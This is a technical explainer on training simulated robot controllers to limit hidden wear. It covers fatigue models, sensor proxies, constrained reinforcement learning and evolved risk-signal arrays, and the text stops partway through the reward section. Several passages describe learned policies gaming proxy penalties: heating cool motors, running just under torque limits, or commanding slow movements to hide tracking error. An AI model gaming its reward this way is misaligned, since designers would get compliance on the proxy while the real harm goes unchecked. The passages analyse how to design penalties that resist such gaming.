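# Learning to avoid hidden damage in simulated robots: sensor proxies, learned risk signals and how far they generalise

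## Why a robot's controller cannot see the damage it causes

Damage-avoidance learning uses reinforcement learning to train robot controllers to carry out a task while limiting the wear that the task causes. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives scores, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. For robots, most of this training happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings move, because thousands of failed attempts on a physical robot would take too long and break too much. A simulator can track wear exactly, but a physical robot usually has no sensor for it, so a controller trained with this information must later work without it.

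For example, a simulated arm might lift boxes onto a shelf, with each heavy lift wearing a little metal off the gear teeth in its shoulder joint. The controller reads the angle and speed of each joint, and those readings look much the same on the thousandth lift as on the first, because the motor pushes a little harder against the extra friction and the arm follows the same path. In *Geometric Attractor Monitoring*, Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud (2026) built this effect into a synthetic test for fault detectors. They shifted the controller's target as the simulated machine degraded, to imitate how a real robot controller compensates for added resistance.

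Wear in a physical arm affects the motor current, but load and temperature have similar effects. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics*, express a joint's degradation as an equivalent load because wear and load affect friction so similarly. Using data from accelerated wear tests, Bittencourt and Axelsson (2014), in *Modeling and Experiment Design for Identification of Wear in a Robot Joint*, found that uncertain temperature and load affected friction more than wear did. According to *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* (2026), a temperature difference of 50 K changes the friction parameters by 40 to 60 per cent, and standard industrial robots have no gearbox temperature sensor. A rise in current can therefore mean a worn gear, a heavier box or a cold start. Worn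 gears also develop more backlash, the angle through which the output shaft can turn while the teeth are out of contact. An encoder on the motor side of the gearbox does not measure this angle directly, but engineers can add a second encoder on the output side, as in *Flatness Based Control of an Industrial Robot Joint Using Secondary Encoders* (2021).

Engineers can detect the wear by stopping work to test for it. Zhou's group moves a single joint back and forth at constant speed, which removes the acceleration terms and lets them separate friction from gravity. With this kind of data, Bittencourt and Axelsson obtained reliable wear estimates even under uncertain load and temperature. *Prognostic Framework for Robotic Manipulators Operating Under Dynamic Task Severities* (2024) relies on periodic accuracy tests because constant measurement during varied tasks may not be feasible. The gear-stage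 data in *Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026) come from a bench test of 400 operating hours, with inspections after 50, 100, 200 and 300 hours. Between inspections, a controller has to choose its lifts without a current measurement of the wear.

### Training and the damage equation

The controller in reinforcement learning is a *policy*, a function that takes the current readings and returns an action, such as a torque for each motor. After each action the simulator returns a *reward*, a number such as +1 when the lifting arm gets a box onto the shelf and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run from a starting position to a set end, such as a single lift. Training repeats episodes and adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization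 Algorithms* (2017), makes these adjustments in small steps by clipping its objective so that a large change to the policy brings no extra gain.

None of this includes wear until someone writes it in. Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, do so with one general equation:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(x(t), a(t), D(t))

D(t) is the *damage state*, the wear the body has accumulated by step t. x(t) stands for physical quantities such as stress and strain, and a(t) for the action. The function g returns the *damage increment*, the damage added in one time step. The group modelled a human knee over a bricklayer's working life as its test body, but the equation applies equally well to a gearbox.

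As an invented example, suppose the gearbox fails at D = 1, a light lift adds 0.00001 to D and a heavy one adds 0.0001. The gearbox then survives 100,000 light lifts or 10,000 heavy ones. Because g also depends on D, wear can speed up as it accumulates. If a heavy lift instead adds 0.0001 × (1 + 4D), because worn teeth mesh badly, the gearbox lasts only about 4,000 heavy lifts, and a heavy lift does more than three times as much damage at D = 0.9 as at D = 0.1.

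Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, counts downwards, from an intact body:

M(t+1) = M(t) − d(a(t), M(t)) / κ

M is the remaining integrity, d is the wear of ordinary use, and κ is the *wear resistance*, a hidden property of each body that sets how fast it wears under a given load. An arm with twice the κ loses half as much integrity per lift. Like the damage itself, κ is unknown, and the only way to measure it is to do work that wears the arm.

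### Acting on readings that omit the damage

If the policy observed the damage D along with the joint angles, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process, a model in which the present state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Because the policy observes only angles and speeds, the problem is instead a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Åström in 1965. The simulator still computes each step from the full state, including D. Two arms at D = 0.1 and D = 0.9 can produce identical observations, and a policy that uses only the present observation must treat them alike, although the next heavy lift would harm the worn arm three times as much.

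The usual remedy is to give the controller memory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) explains that an agent in a POMDP has to infer the true state from a sequence of observations, and in practice it works from a compact summary of them. How much this helps depends on how the damage affects the readings. The maintenance simulator in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an unobserved wear variable that makes a healthy machine more likely to degrade and a repair less effective, so a run of breakdowns and poor repairs is evidence of wear. But if a simulator treats D as a running total with no effect on friction or backlash, no sensor reading, however precise, can show that the damage has grown.

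Even then, a policy could estimate damage by adding up the loads it has imposed. In another test, the same paper hides a cart's position and notes that an agent can reconstruct it step by step from the velocity. An agent can track damage in a similar way if it knows g. But when κ differs from one arm to the next, the sum becomes inaccurate, and the agent observes no error that it could use to correct the sum.

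### Falls, wear and weakened joints

Slow wear differs from two other kinds of harm that robot-learning researchers study, and the difference determines which of their methods also apply to wear.

A sudden failure, such as a walking robot's fall, is obvious when it happens. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) studies agents that see only some features of their situation but receive an explicit alarm when something goes wrong. Ameloot's algorithm removes a combination of feature and action from the agent's repertoire the first time it leads to an alarm. The lifting arm receives no such alarm, on the first heavy lift or on the thousandth. When a tooth finally breaks, the last lift did no more to cause it than any of the thousands before it. A badly worn gearbox does closely match one part of Ameloot's analysis, which describes zones where no alarm is immediate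 but an agent can no longer reliably avoid one. The agent therefore has to anticipate the alarm from very early on.

The other related problem is controlling a robot with a part that has already weakened. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give every joint a health value between 0 and 1 and multiply the policy's command by it, so a joint at 0.3 carries out 30 per cent of the command. In their main tests, the degraded joints have values of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0, normally fixed for the whole episode. The simulator draws these values at random, and the policy's actions never lower them. A policy trained this way learns to shift effort onto its healthy joints and gains nothing by sparing them.

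Research on slow wear borrows from work on sudden failures and work on weakened joints. The first provides *safety critics*, which are learned functions that estimate the probability or cost of future constraint violations. The second provides ways to estimate a hidden condition from recent movement.

### Where the simulator's damage record can enter

In simulation, the damage state D is a variable in a program, and researchers can use it wherever they like. Data that the simulator supplies during training but that the deployed policy will not have is called *privileged information*. Researchers can use D in four places in a study, and each use requires a different assumption about the robot that will eventually be deployed.

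| Where D enters | What it does there | What this assumes about the deployed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Damage lowers the score during training | It needs no wear sensor, but it must wear roughly as the simulator says |
| Critic | A helper function uses D to predict future reward during training | The same, provided that the machine runs without the critic |
| Policy's observation | The policy reads D and chooses its action accordingly | It has a wear sensor, or an estimate good enough to replace one |
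| Final evaluation | Researchers compare the total damage of finished policies | It needs no sensor, but the ranking carries over only if real wear resembles simulated wear |

The simplest way to make damage affect the controller's learning is through the reward. Maass and colleagues subtract a multiple of each damage increment from the task reward. They also subtract penalties for remembered harm and for the Computational Afferent Trace (CAT), a risk signal between 0 and 1 that an evolved sensor array produces. If a heavy lift earns 1 point and adds 0.0001 of damage, the damage multiple must exceed 10,000 before the damage penalty outweighs the point.

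Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025) write in *Prolonging Tool Life* that sensors cannot directly measure the lifespan of a tool that a robot holds, and they take the same approach. At the end of each episode, they compute the stresses in the tool, convert them into damage with Miner's rule, the standard sum for metal fatigue, and reward the robot for the tool's remaining life. The robot gets this reward only if it has completed the task, since otherwise it would get the most by leaving the tool alone. Simulated tools lasted up to 8.01 times as long according to the paper's abstract and up to 12.54 times according to its introduction, so the exact size of the gain is unclear. The robot never measures the damage itself. It learns habits, such as loading the sturdier part of a tool, and if its observations contain no sign of wear, it will apply the same habits to a new tool and to one about to break.

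A *critic* is a second learned function that predicts future reward, and training algorithms use its predictions to determine whether an action turned out better than expected. A critic that receives D can make separate predictions for fresh and worn gearboxes instead of averaging over them. The deployed arm does not need D, because ordinary critics are used only during training. Zhang and colleagues do not test this option, since their critic receives the same estimated health as the policy. The option is also unavailable for a safety critic that blocks dangerous actions after deployment, because that critic would need D on the real machine.

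A policy that observes D directly would probably perform best in simulation, but it could not run on an arm without a wear sensor. Researchers therefore give the policy a substitute. Zhang's group trains an estimator to predict the true health values from the last ten steps of observations and actions, and gives its output to the policy. In the knee study, the policy observes the CAT and an age factor. That study computes the CAT from simulated stress, strain and shear, so a machine that uses it must measure or estimate those quantities. The age factor works as a substitute for wear as long as bodies of the same age have worn about equally.

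Final evaluation is the least demanding use of D. Maass describes it well as an experimenter reading the whole life from outside the "observation boundary" and changing nothing inside it. The earlier study by Maass and colleagues separates the two less clearly, because its search for good sensor designs scores each candidate by task performance minus a multiple of total damage. The simulator's D has therefore already influenced the sensors before it is used to evaluate them. The study also reports a total damage of −0.045 for its full system, which is hard to reconcile with its definition of the damage state as never negative, unless the total includes some repair or offset.

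Evaluations of this kind take far more time and equipment outside the simulator. Wu's group used physical tools until they broke. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues had access to data from an automotive fleet of about 5,000 robots and studied 21 of them for up to three years. They had five confirmed failures to check their method against.

### A budget for damage

A penalty in the reward requires someone to decide how many delivered boxes a unit of damage is worth. A maintenance engineer is more likely to know how long the gearbox should last. The *constrained Markov decision process*, which the literature credits to Altman in 1999, takes its limit in that form:

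maximise E[Σ r(t)] subject to E[Σ c(t)] ≤ d

Here r is the reward, c is a cost at each step, d is the budget, and E is the average over many runs. The constraint restricts "the set of allowable policies" (*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, 2025), and training looks for the best policy among those left. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the same structure with several constraints.

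If the cost is the damage increment, its sum over an episode is the damage at the end minus the damage at the start. With the constant increments from the lifting example, a gearbox that should last 50,000 lifts has a damage budget of 0.00002 per lift on average, so one lift in nine can be heavy.

The formula is poorly suited to wear for two reasons. First, many algorithms discount future costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.99, damage 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its size, although the gear teeth lose the same amount of metal whenever it occurs. Second, the average hides damage to individual machines. If nine arms finish with no damage and the tenth finishes at D = 1, the mean is 0.1, so the group meets a budget of 0.1 even though one gearbox is broken.

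When the state is partly hidden as well, the model becomes a constrained POMDP, and the missing information reduces the reward a policy can earn. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a small example in which a policy without access to the full state earned a reward of 3.426, while a policy with access earned 4.162. Their constraint costs were nearly equal (0.684 and 0.692). The policy without access was an approximate solution, so part of the 18 per cent gap in reward may be due to the solver.

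Such comparisons require a way to add up the damage. A common training method also needs this measurement, because it raises the penalty for damage while the measured total exceeds the budget and lowers it again afterwards. During training the simulator provides the measurement, and the resulting policy keeps the *simulated* gearbox within its budget. On the deployed arm nobody can tell from the joint angles how much of the budget is left, so the controller has no way to stop when the budget runs out. A limit that a real machine can check has to be stated in terms of a *proxy*, a measurable quantity such as motor current, strain or a count of exceeded limits. The constraint then applies only to the proxy, so an arm can stay within its motor-current budget on every shift and still wear out early if its gears are softer than the designers assumed.

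## How damage is computed in simulation and what can be measured in its place

Researchers need a way to calculate damage before they can choose a proxy for it, but most robot simulators do not include one. These simulators treat parts as *rigid bodies*, which never bend or crack, and at each step compute how the parts move, the torque at every joint and the force at every contact. To track damage, researchers have to add a separate model that takes these loads as input. For metal parts, they usually use an engineering model of *fatigue*, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads that are each too small to break the part.

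### From torque to damage

The calculation starts with a load history, such as the torque at the lifting arm's shoulder at every time step. Stress inside the metal makes cracks grow, so a detailed model converts torque into stress. *MOBIUS* (2025), which describes a walking and climbing robot, does this with a standard gear-design formula and reports a bending stress of 496 megapascals on the gear teeth at a peak walking torque of 2.5 N m. Wu and colleagues analysed their tools with the finite element method, which divides an object into small pieces and computes the stress in each. Simpler models treat torque as the load, which is reasonable when stress is proportional to torque.

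Laboratory fatigue tests repeat the same cycle until the specimen breaks, but the torque in a working joint rises and falls irregularly. *Rainflow counting* splits such a history into complete cycles of different sizes. Suppose the torque goes from 0 up to 150 N m, down to 50, up to 200 and back to 0. Rainflow counting treats the dip from 150 to 50 and back as an interruption of one large rise and counts it as a full cycle of 100 N m. Removing the dip leaves one full cycle from 0 to 200 and back. Counting each rise or fall as half a cycle would instead give ranges of 150, 100, 150 and 200 N m.

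The *load-life curve* gives the number of cycles of each size that the part can survive:

N(S) = N0 (S0/S)^m

N(S) is the number of cycles at load S before failure, N0 is the number at a reference load S0, and m sets how steeply life falls as the load rises. Doubling the load divides the life by 2^m. With m = 3, the naive method would give 12.5 per cent less damage than rainflow counting for the history above, because it breaks up the largest cycle. The curve for the steel in the MOBIUS gears gives about 280,000 cycles before failure at 496 megapascals. If the robot loaded the same tooth to that stress once a second, the tooth would last about 78 hours.

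*Miner's rule* then adds up the cycles. If a part survives N(S) cycles at load S, each of those cycles uses up 1/N(S) of its life:

D = Σ n(S) / N(S)

Here n(S) is the number of cycles the part has endured at load S, and the rule predicts failure when D reaches 1.

In an invented example, a shoulder gearbox survives 1,000,000 cycles at 100 N m, with m = 3. Each day the arm makes 5,000 light lifts, in which the torque rises from zero to 100 N m and returns, and 500 heavy lifts that reach 200 N m. The light lifts use up 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.005 of the gearbox's life. At 200 N m the gearbox survives only 1,000,000 × (100/200)³ = 125,000 cycles, so the heavy lifts use up 500 / 125,000 = 0.004. The daily total is 0.009, so the gearbox lasts about 111 days. Heavy lifts make up 9 per cent of the cycles and do 44 per cent of the damage.

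Using only the average load overestimates the gearbox's life. The average over the 5,500 lifts is 109 N m, which gives a predicted life of about 140 days. That is 26 per cent too long, because the cube of the average load is smaller than the average of the cubed loads. The error grows with the exponent. At m = 8 the gearbox lasts 7.5 days, but the prediction from the average load is 91 days.

At m = 1 the average would be exactly right, and some kinds of wear come close to this. Sliding surfaces, for example, lose material roughly in proportion to load and sliding distance (Archard's law). The average torque can therefore be a fair guide to how fast gear teeth rub away, even when it is a poor guide to how soon they crack.

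Miner's rule is difficult to use in a training loop for two reasons. First, a cycle is complete only when the load has returned, so the simulator often cannot assign the cycle's damage to the action that caused it. Second, each cycle adds very little damage. A light lift in the example adds 0.000001 to D, and the gearbox makes about 611,000 lifts before it fails, far more than a training episode can contain. Researchers can address the second problem by shortening the simulated machine's life. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy* (2020) gives a simulated electric motor a target life of nine seconds, or 900 control steps, and the learner loses the most reward when the motor's remaining life departs from the plan.

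Miner's rule also assumes that a heavy lift does the same damage in the first week as in the last, and that the order of the loads makes no difference. These assumptions often fail in real parts when loads change.

### Gear damage and falls in a walking robot

In *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017) applied a sum of this kind to a robot while it was learning. A learner has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best, and random actions make the motors reverse often. Each time the torque changes direction, the gear teeth cross the backlash gap and strike on the other side. The group's two-legged robot at TU Delft, Leo, has a last gear of anodised aluminium with 45 teeth. According to the paper, Leo's gearboxes could withstand only five minutes of learning from scratch.

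The group compared nine exploration strategies in a simulator of Leo because running the comparison on the physical robot would have kept damaging it. The learner chose among seven voltages for each motor about 30 times a second, and its reward favoured fast, energy-efficient walking. Each time the gear teeth re-engaged, the simulator used the size of the torque to estimate N, the number of fully reversed cycles the gear would survive at that torque, and added 1/(45N) to a fatigue total J. A gear fails at J = 1, but the simulated gear keeps working after that, so the final J is roughly the number of gears a real robot would have used up. The simulator counted falls separately.

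These are the results for seven of the strategies, averaged over 50 runs each, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for J:

| Strategy | How it chooses the voltage | Gear fatigue J | Falls | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Always the one with the highest estimated value | 68.7 ± 34.0 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| ε-greedy | As greedy, but at random in 5% of steps | 79.1 ± 21.2 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
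| ε-OU | As greedy, with slowly drifting noise in 5% of steps | 63.2 ± 30.8 | 2,098 | 2,012 |
| OU | As greedy, with slowly drifting noise in every step | 58.3 ± 2.3 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| PADA | Within one voltage level of the previous action | 1.9 ± 1.1 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| PADA-2 | Within two voltage levels of the previous action | 4.9 ± 1.0 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| OU-PADA | As PADA, plus slowly drifting noise | 2.9 ± 2.7 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

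PADA, short for Previous Action-Dependent Action, cut gear fatigue to about a fortieth of the ε-greedy level. The predicted time to the first gear failure at the start of learning rose from 4.4 minutes to 339 minutes. But the robot fell 44 per cent more often. The group attributes this to PADA preventing the robot from reversing its motors at once, which it may need to do when it is about to fall. The results for PADA-2, which adds two choices of voltage, fit this explanation. The robot had 42 per cent fewer falls than with PADA, but gear fatigue more than doubled.

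No strategy had both the least fatigue and the fewest falls, and J gives no way to weigh one against the other. PADA is the best choice in the table for the robot's body if falls do no damage. But if each fall does even a hundredth of a gear's worth of damage, PADA's 5,099 falls add the equivalent of 51 gears, and PADA-2, with 30 falls, becomes the better choice. The group left the choice to the designer, but recommended PADA, PADA-2 or OU-PADA for Leo because its aluminium gears are so weak.

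The difference between PADA and the unrestricted strategies is far larger than the uncertainty. The differences in J among greedy, ε-greedy and ε-OU do not clearly exceed it, because their intervals overlap widely. The paper's text contradicts its results table in two places. According to one sentence, PADA shortens the time to failure, and according to another, OU-PADA is just behind greedy in the number of falls. The abstract and conclusion agree with the table.

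It is harder to tell how well J matches real gear damage. The predicted 4.4 minutes is close to the five minutes reported for Leo's gearboxes, but the agreement is not independent evidence, because that figure and the method for estimating N both come from Meijdam's 2013 master's thesis. Meijdam did show on a physical motor of the same type that limiting changes in the control signal lengthens its life. But the simulator spreads damage evenly over all 45 teeth. If a hip swings through 60 degrees, only about eight teeth on its last gear carry any load, and they would wear out about six times as fast as J predicts.

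J also omits some loads, including foot impacts and large torques that never change direction. After learning with OU noise, Leo's swinging foot was moving at 0.87 metres per second just before it hit the ground, compared with 0.66 after ε-greedy learning. The group presumed that the faster impact did more damage, but J could not include it.

### Torque, current and distance travelled

The simulator can compute J because it has the exact torque at every step. A deployed robot usually has to estimate torque from motor current. As the motor warms up, it may produce less torque from the same current, so the estimate can overstate the load on the gears. The policy in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) was trained with a hidden torque loss of this kind so that the robot would keep running despite it.

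Torque is still the natural proxy for gear fatigue, provided that the agent's score treats large torques as severely as the load-life curve does. Many scores do not. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATA*, give the policy of a four-legged robot a "fatigue" reading ζ for each motor:

ζ(t) = (ζ(t−1) + |τ| dt) β

Here τ is the torque, dt is the length of a time step, and β is a recovery factor below 1. The reading is intended to prevent prolonged high loads and the wear that follows. *GPO* (2026) uses the same formula for a four-legged and a six-legged robot and adds a penalty on the reading.

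ζ differs from fatigue damage in two ways. It is proportional to torque, so one lift at 200 N m adds as much as two lifts of the same duration at 100 N m. In the gearbox example, the single heavy lift does four times as much damage as the two light ones. An agent that combines lifts and works slightly faster would lower ζ while wearing out the gearbox sooner. ζ also fades with time, whereas a crack does not shrink when the robot rests. This makes ζ closer to muscle tiredness, which inspired it, than to wear.

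Torque at the robot's wrist can also be a poor guide to stress elsewhere. Wu and colleagues trained one policy to minimise this torque. The policy did poorly with one of their four tools because the contact points with the lowest torque put the most stress on the tool.

Distance travelled is a simpler measure still. Li, Zeng and Li (2026), in *RUL-Aware RRT*, present a motion planner, not a learned policy, that makes it costlier to move joints with little life left. Each joint starts with a remaining life of 1,000 units and loses it as its total rotation θ grows:

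remaining life = 1,000 × (1 − θ/1,000)^p

After 80 simulated pick-and-place tasks with a six-joint arm and p = 0.8, the weakest joint had 733 units of life left, compared with 704 under an ordinary planner. The gain was 4.1 per cent at p = 0.8, 1.7 per cent at p = 1 and 0.5 per cent at p = 1.5. Under the paper's formula, wear speeds up near failure at p = 0.8, while at p = 1.5 a joint loses life fastest when it is new. The paper wrongly presents p = 1.5 as the setting where wear speeds up near failure.

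Joint rotation accounts for the sliding distance in Archard's law but not the load. Under this measure, an arm carrying a 20 kg box wears its joints exactly as fast as an empty arm making the same movements, and a planner can protect a weak joint by moving it less, even if that joint then has to hold most of the weight.

### Temperature

Motor temperature follows electrical heating, which grows with the square of the torque. Temperature therefore gives heavy loads more weight than average torque does, though less than fatigue does. For the day of 5,500 lifts, an estimate from the mean squared torque predicts a life of 127 days, compared with the true 111. At m = 8 it predicts 69 days instead of 7.5. Heat also builds up when the arm holds a box still, which adds no load cycles. If the agent rests between heavy lifts, the motor cools, but the damage to the gear teeth remains.

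Overheating, like wear, develops too slowly for an agent to learn from it directly. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) quantify this for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. A training episode lasts only a few seconds, and even in 20 seconds an extra 10 watts of heating raises a motor's temperature by only about half a degree. If the extra heating continues, the motor eventually settles about 20 degrees hotter than it otherwise would.

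The group therefore penalised the motors' eventual temperature. They fitted a thermal model to two runs of more than four hours each on one robot, and it predicted motor temperatures in 21 further runs with an average error below 1 °C. During training, the model uses about one second of torques and joint speeds to compute the temperature each motor would settle at if the robot kept walking that way. The policy never observes temperature. Carrying a 5 kg load, the physical robot overheated after 19 minutes with a policy trained without the thermal penalty. With the new policy, it walked for 174 minutes until the battery was empty. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large, and the new policy was tested in a warmer room.

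The same idea could work for fatigue. Unlike temperature, fatigue damage never settles at a final level, but the damage per cycle also follows from how the robot is currently moving, so an agent could learn from it within seconds.

The Go2 study also shows how easily a policy could exploit a badly designed penalty. An earlier method penalised uneven mechanical power across the joints. Ségas and colleagues point out that a policy could lower a similar penalty on uneven temperatures by heating its cool motors, so they penalised the hottest motors instead. They also gave the thermal model the commanded walking speed rather than the measured one, to prevent the policy from exploiting the reward. The model includes cooling by moving air, so a policy could presumably have lowered its predicted temperatures by walking faster than instructed.

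A direct penalty on temperature can make a robot too cautious. The policy in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) learned to keep its motors below their temperature limit with a 3 kg load, but it also walked cautiously when the motors were cool, which hindered it on steep slopes and stairs. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) addresses this with a second policy that adjusts the first one's actions according to motor temperature.

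### Vibration, strain, contact force and tracking error

Vibration is mostly a symptom of damage that has already happened. A pitted bearing or a chipped tooth produces a small shock each time it comes round, and an accelerometer can pick up the repeating pattern. Before a defect forms there is little to detect, so vibration gives late warning of fatigue. Vibration also depends strongly on speed. An agent can make a damaged gearbox quieter by turning it slowly under the same load, but each turn still does about as much damage. Vibration is also hard to use in training, because a rigid-body simulator has no gear teeth to rattle unless someone models them.

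A strain gauge measures how much a surface stretches, which makes it the closest of these proxies to the stress that drives fatigue. However, it covers only the spot where it is glued. A gauge on the arm's upper link does not measure the stress at the root of a gear tooth, and an agent penalised for that gauge's readings may learn a posture that moves the load to a part without a gauge. In simulation, finite element analysis avoids this problem because it covers the whole object, and Wu and colleagues measure the whole tool's damage by its most damaged piece.

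Contact force tracks damage from impacts, such as a foot striking the ground. In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025), a one-legged robot performed somersaults under two policies. The policy trained without a penalty on transmission load broke an ankle gear on its second trial, while the one trained with the penalty completed eight trials without a failure. With the penalty, the estimated peak torque from landing fell from about 21 to 17 N m. On a load-life curve with an exponent of m = 3, that reduction would not quite double the gear's life. Because the gear broke on the second trial, the load was probably close to its breaking strength. The experiment is therefore better evidence about overload than about slow wear, and it includes only one broken gear.

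Peak contact force leaves out how often contacts occur. If an agent replaces one hard push with ten pushes at half the force, the peak halves and the damage at m = 3 rises by a quarter. Contact force also leaves out the loads when an arm swings a heavy box through the air and touches nothing else.

*Tracking error* is the difference between a joint's commanded position and the position it reached. It can grow as gears develop backlash, as friction rises or as a motor weakens. But a good controller corrects much of the error, and a motor-side encoder does not detect the backlash. Healthy gearboxes also have errors. *Modeling Load-, Velocity-, and Temperature-Dependent Transmission Errors of Cycloidal Drives* (2026) treats the error of one common type of robot gearbox as a function of those three conditions, so a change in error may only mean that the arm has picked up a heavier box. Tracking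 error is also the easiest of these measurements for an agent to manipulate, because the agent chooses the targets. If it commands only slow movements that the joint can follow closely, the error stays small however heavy the load is.

### Counting exceeded limits

Manufacturers publish limits for torque, force, speed and temperature, so a robot can count how often it exceeds them without any model of damage. A constrained Markov decision process can use this count directly, with a cost of 1 for each *constraint violation* and 0 otherwise. The count is a fair measure of harm that begins at a threshold, such as a bent shaft or a burnt motor winding. Maass and colleagues list constraint violations, fatigue and small tears in tissue among the things their damage function g can represent.

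For fatigue, a count of violations leaves out every load below the limit. Suppose the lifting arm has a torque limit of 150 N m. Its 500 heavy lifts a day count as violations, but its 5,000 light lifts do not, although they do 56 per cent of the damage. If the arm stops making heavy lifts, it records no violations, yet by Miner's rule the gearbox still fails after 200 days. The load-life curve has no threshold, so every cycle below the limit uses up some life. Some steels have a stress below which cracks hardly grow, and a limit set at that level would leave out only harmless cycles. But a torque limit that protects a gearbox from breaking at once is usually much higher.

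An agent that learns from this count has an incentive to work just below the limit. If the arm makes all 5,500 daily lifts at 149 N m, perhaps because it moves light boxes faster, the count drops from 500 to zero, but the gearbox lasts 55 days instead of 111.

The count also ignores how far a load exceeds the limit. A lift at 300 N m does about eight times as much damage as one at 151 N m, but each adds one violation. The counting rule can also encourage harmful behaviour. If every time step above the limit counts as a violation, the agent can lower its count by replacing a long, moderate overload with a short, violent one. If only separate events count, the agent can lower its count by staying above the limit once it has crossed it.

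Engineers can recover much of the missing information by using many limits instead of one. A robot that counts the load cycles above 50, 75, 100 N m and so on records nearly all the load data used in Miner's rule, including the light lifts. To calculate damage from those counts, the controller also needs N0 and m for its own gearbox, and both can differ between two gearboxes of the same model.

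## Damage sensors designed by evolution

A designer who counts loads at many levels still has to choose which readings to count, where to put the limits and how much weight to give each one. Maass and colleagues leave these choices to an evolutionary search in a method they call Afferent Learning, after the afferent nerve fibres that carry signals from the body to the brain. An outer loop proposes designs for an array of simulated sensors, and an inner loop trains a policy with each design by reinforcement learning. The search then moves towards the designs whose policies did best. The array outputs the CAT, which the policy observes and which also lowers its reward.

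### From readings to a risk signal

The array consists of many units, and every unit receives the same list of readings x(t). For the lifting arm, the list could contain torque, strain and temperature, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A unit first reduces the list to one number, a weighted sum called a *projection*:

u(t) = w · x(t)

The squares of the weights w add up to 1. With three equal weights of 0.577, readings of 0.4 each give u = 0.69.

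The unit then compares u with a threshold θ and blends the result with its own previous output:

a(t) = (1 − β) a(t−1) + β σ(α(u(t) − θ)), where β = Δt / (τ + Δt)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It returns 0.5 when u is at the threshold, and the gain α sets how sharply it switches from low to high there. The blending is called *leaky integration* because the output builds up under a sustained load and drains away afterwards. The time constant τ sets how slowly the output rises and falls, and Δt is the length of a time step.

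The CAT is a weighted average of all the units' outputs:

CAT(t) = Σ v_i a_i(t)

The weights v_i are never negative and add up to 1, which keeps the CAT between 0 and 1.

However, projection weights can be negative, and a unit with a negative weight on a reading responds less as that reading rises. In the array that evolved for the knee, the ten units assigned to the kneecap region had average weights of −0.21 on stress and −0.20 on a proxy for exceeded constraints. These units lower the CAT when stress rises. Other units may outweigh them, but the design doesn't guarantee that a heavier load produces a higher CAT.

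The group divides its 64 units into six arrays and labels each array with a part of the knee, such as the cruciate ligaments. It chose the labels by looking at the evolved weights, and it gave two arrays with quite different weights the same label, the top of the shin bone. Every unit receives the same readings, so the labels do not refer to sensor positions.

### What one unit remembers

In an invented example, a unit has a time step of 1, a time constant of 4, a gain of 10 and a threshold of 0.5. Its β is 1/5 = 0.2, so at each step it keeps 80 per cent of its old output and adds 20 per cent of the sigmoid's value.

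Suppose heavy lifting gives an input of 0.7. The sigmoid returns σ(10 × 0.2) = 0.88, and over five steps the unit's output rises from 0 to 0.18, 0.32, 0.43, 0.52 and 0.59. When the arm then rests, the input drops to 0.2 and the sigmoid returns 0.05. The output falls to 0.33 after three steps of rest and to 0.11 after ten, although the gear teeth are still just as worn.

If the arm repeats this pattern a thousand times, the unit still ends the last rest at about 0.11, even though the gearbox has about a thousand times as much damage as after the first round. The CAT therefore tracks recent load and does not estimate the damage state D.

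A longer time constant does not solve this. With τ = 999, the unit's output reflects a much longer history, but five heavy steps raise it by only 0.004. Under a steady work pattern, the output still settles at a fixed average while the damage keeps growing. To estimate D, the controller would have to add up the signal over the machine's whole life, and no unit in the array does that. In his later single-life study, Maass adds a lasting record of the damage each activity caused.

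Over a long episode, the leak delays the penalty but does not change its size, because the unit's outputs add up to the same total as the sigmoid's values would without the leak. In the example, more than half of the penalty from the 15 steps arrives during the rest. This may make learning harder, because the agent has to connect a penalty during rest with the earlier lifting.

The sigmoid determines the size of the penalty. It works like a softened count of exceeded limits and, like that count, responds weakly to further increases in load once a limit is passed. Raising the input from 0.7 to 1.0 raises the sigmoid from 0.88 to 0.99, about 13 per cent, while the same increase nearly triples the damage on a load-life curve with an exponent of 3. But the soft threshold also registers lighter loads, since an input of 0.4 still gives 0.27. Using many units with different thresholds and gains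 is a good idea because together they could follow a damage curve fairly closely.

### Damage in the reward

Maass and colleagues train the policy with PPO on this reward:

r(t) = r_task(t) − λ_CAT CAT(t) − λ_D ΔD(t) − λ_mem ŷ(t)

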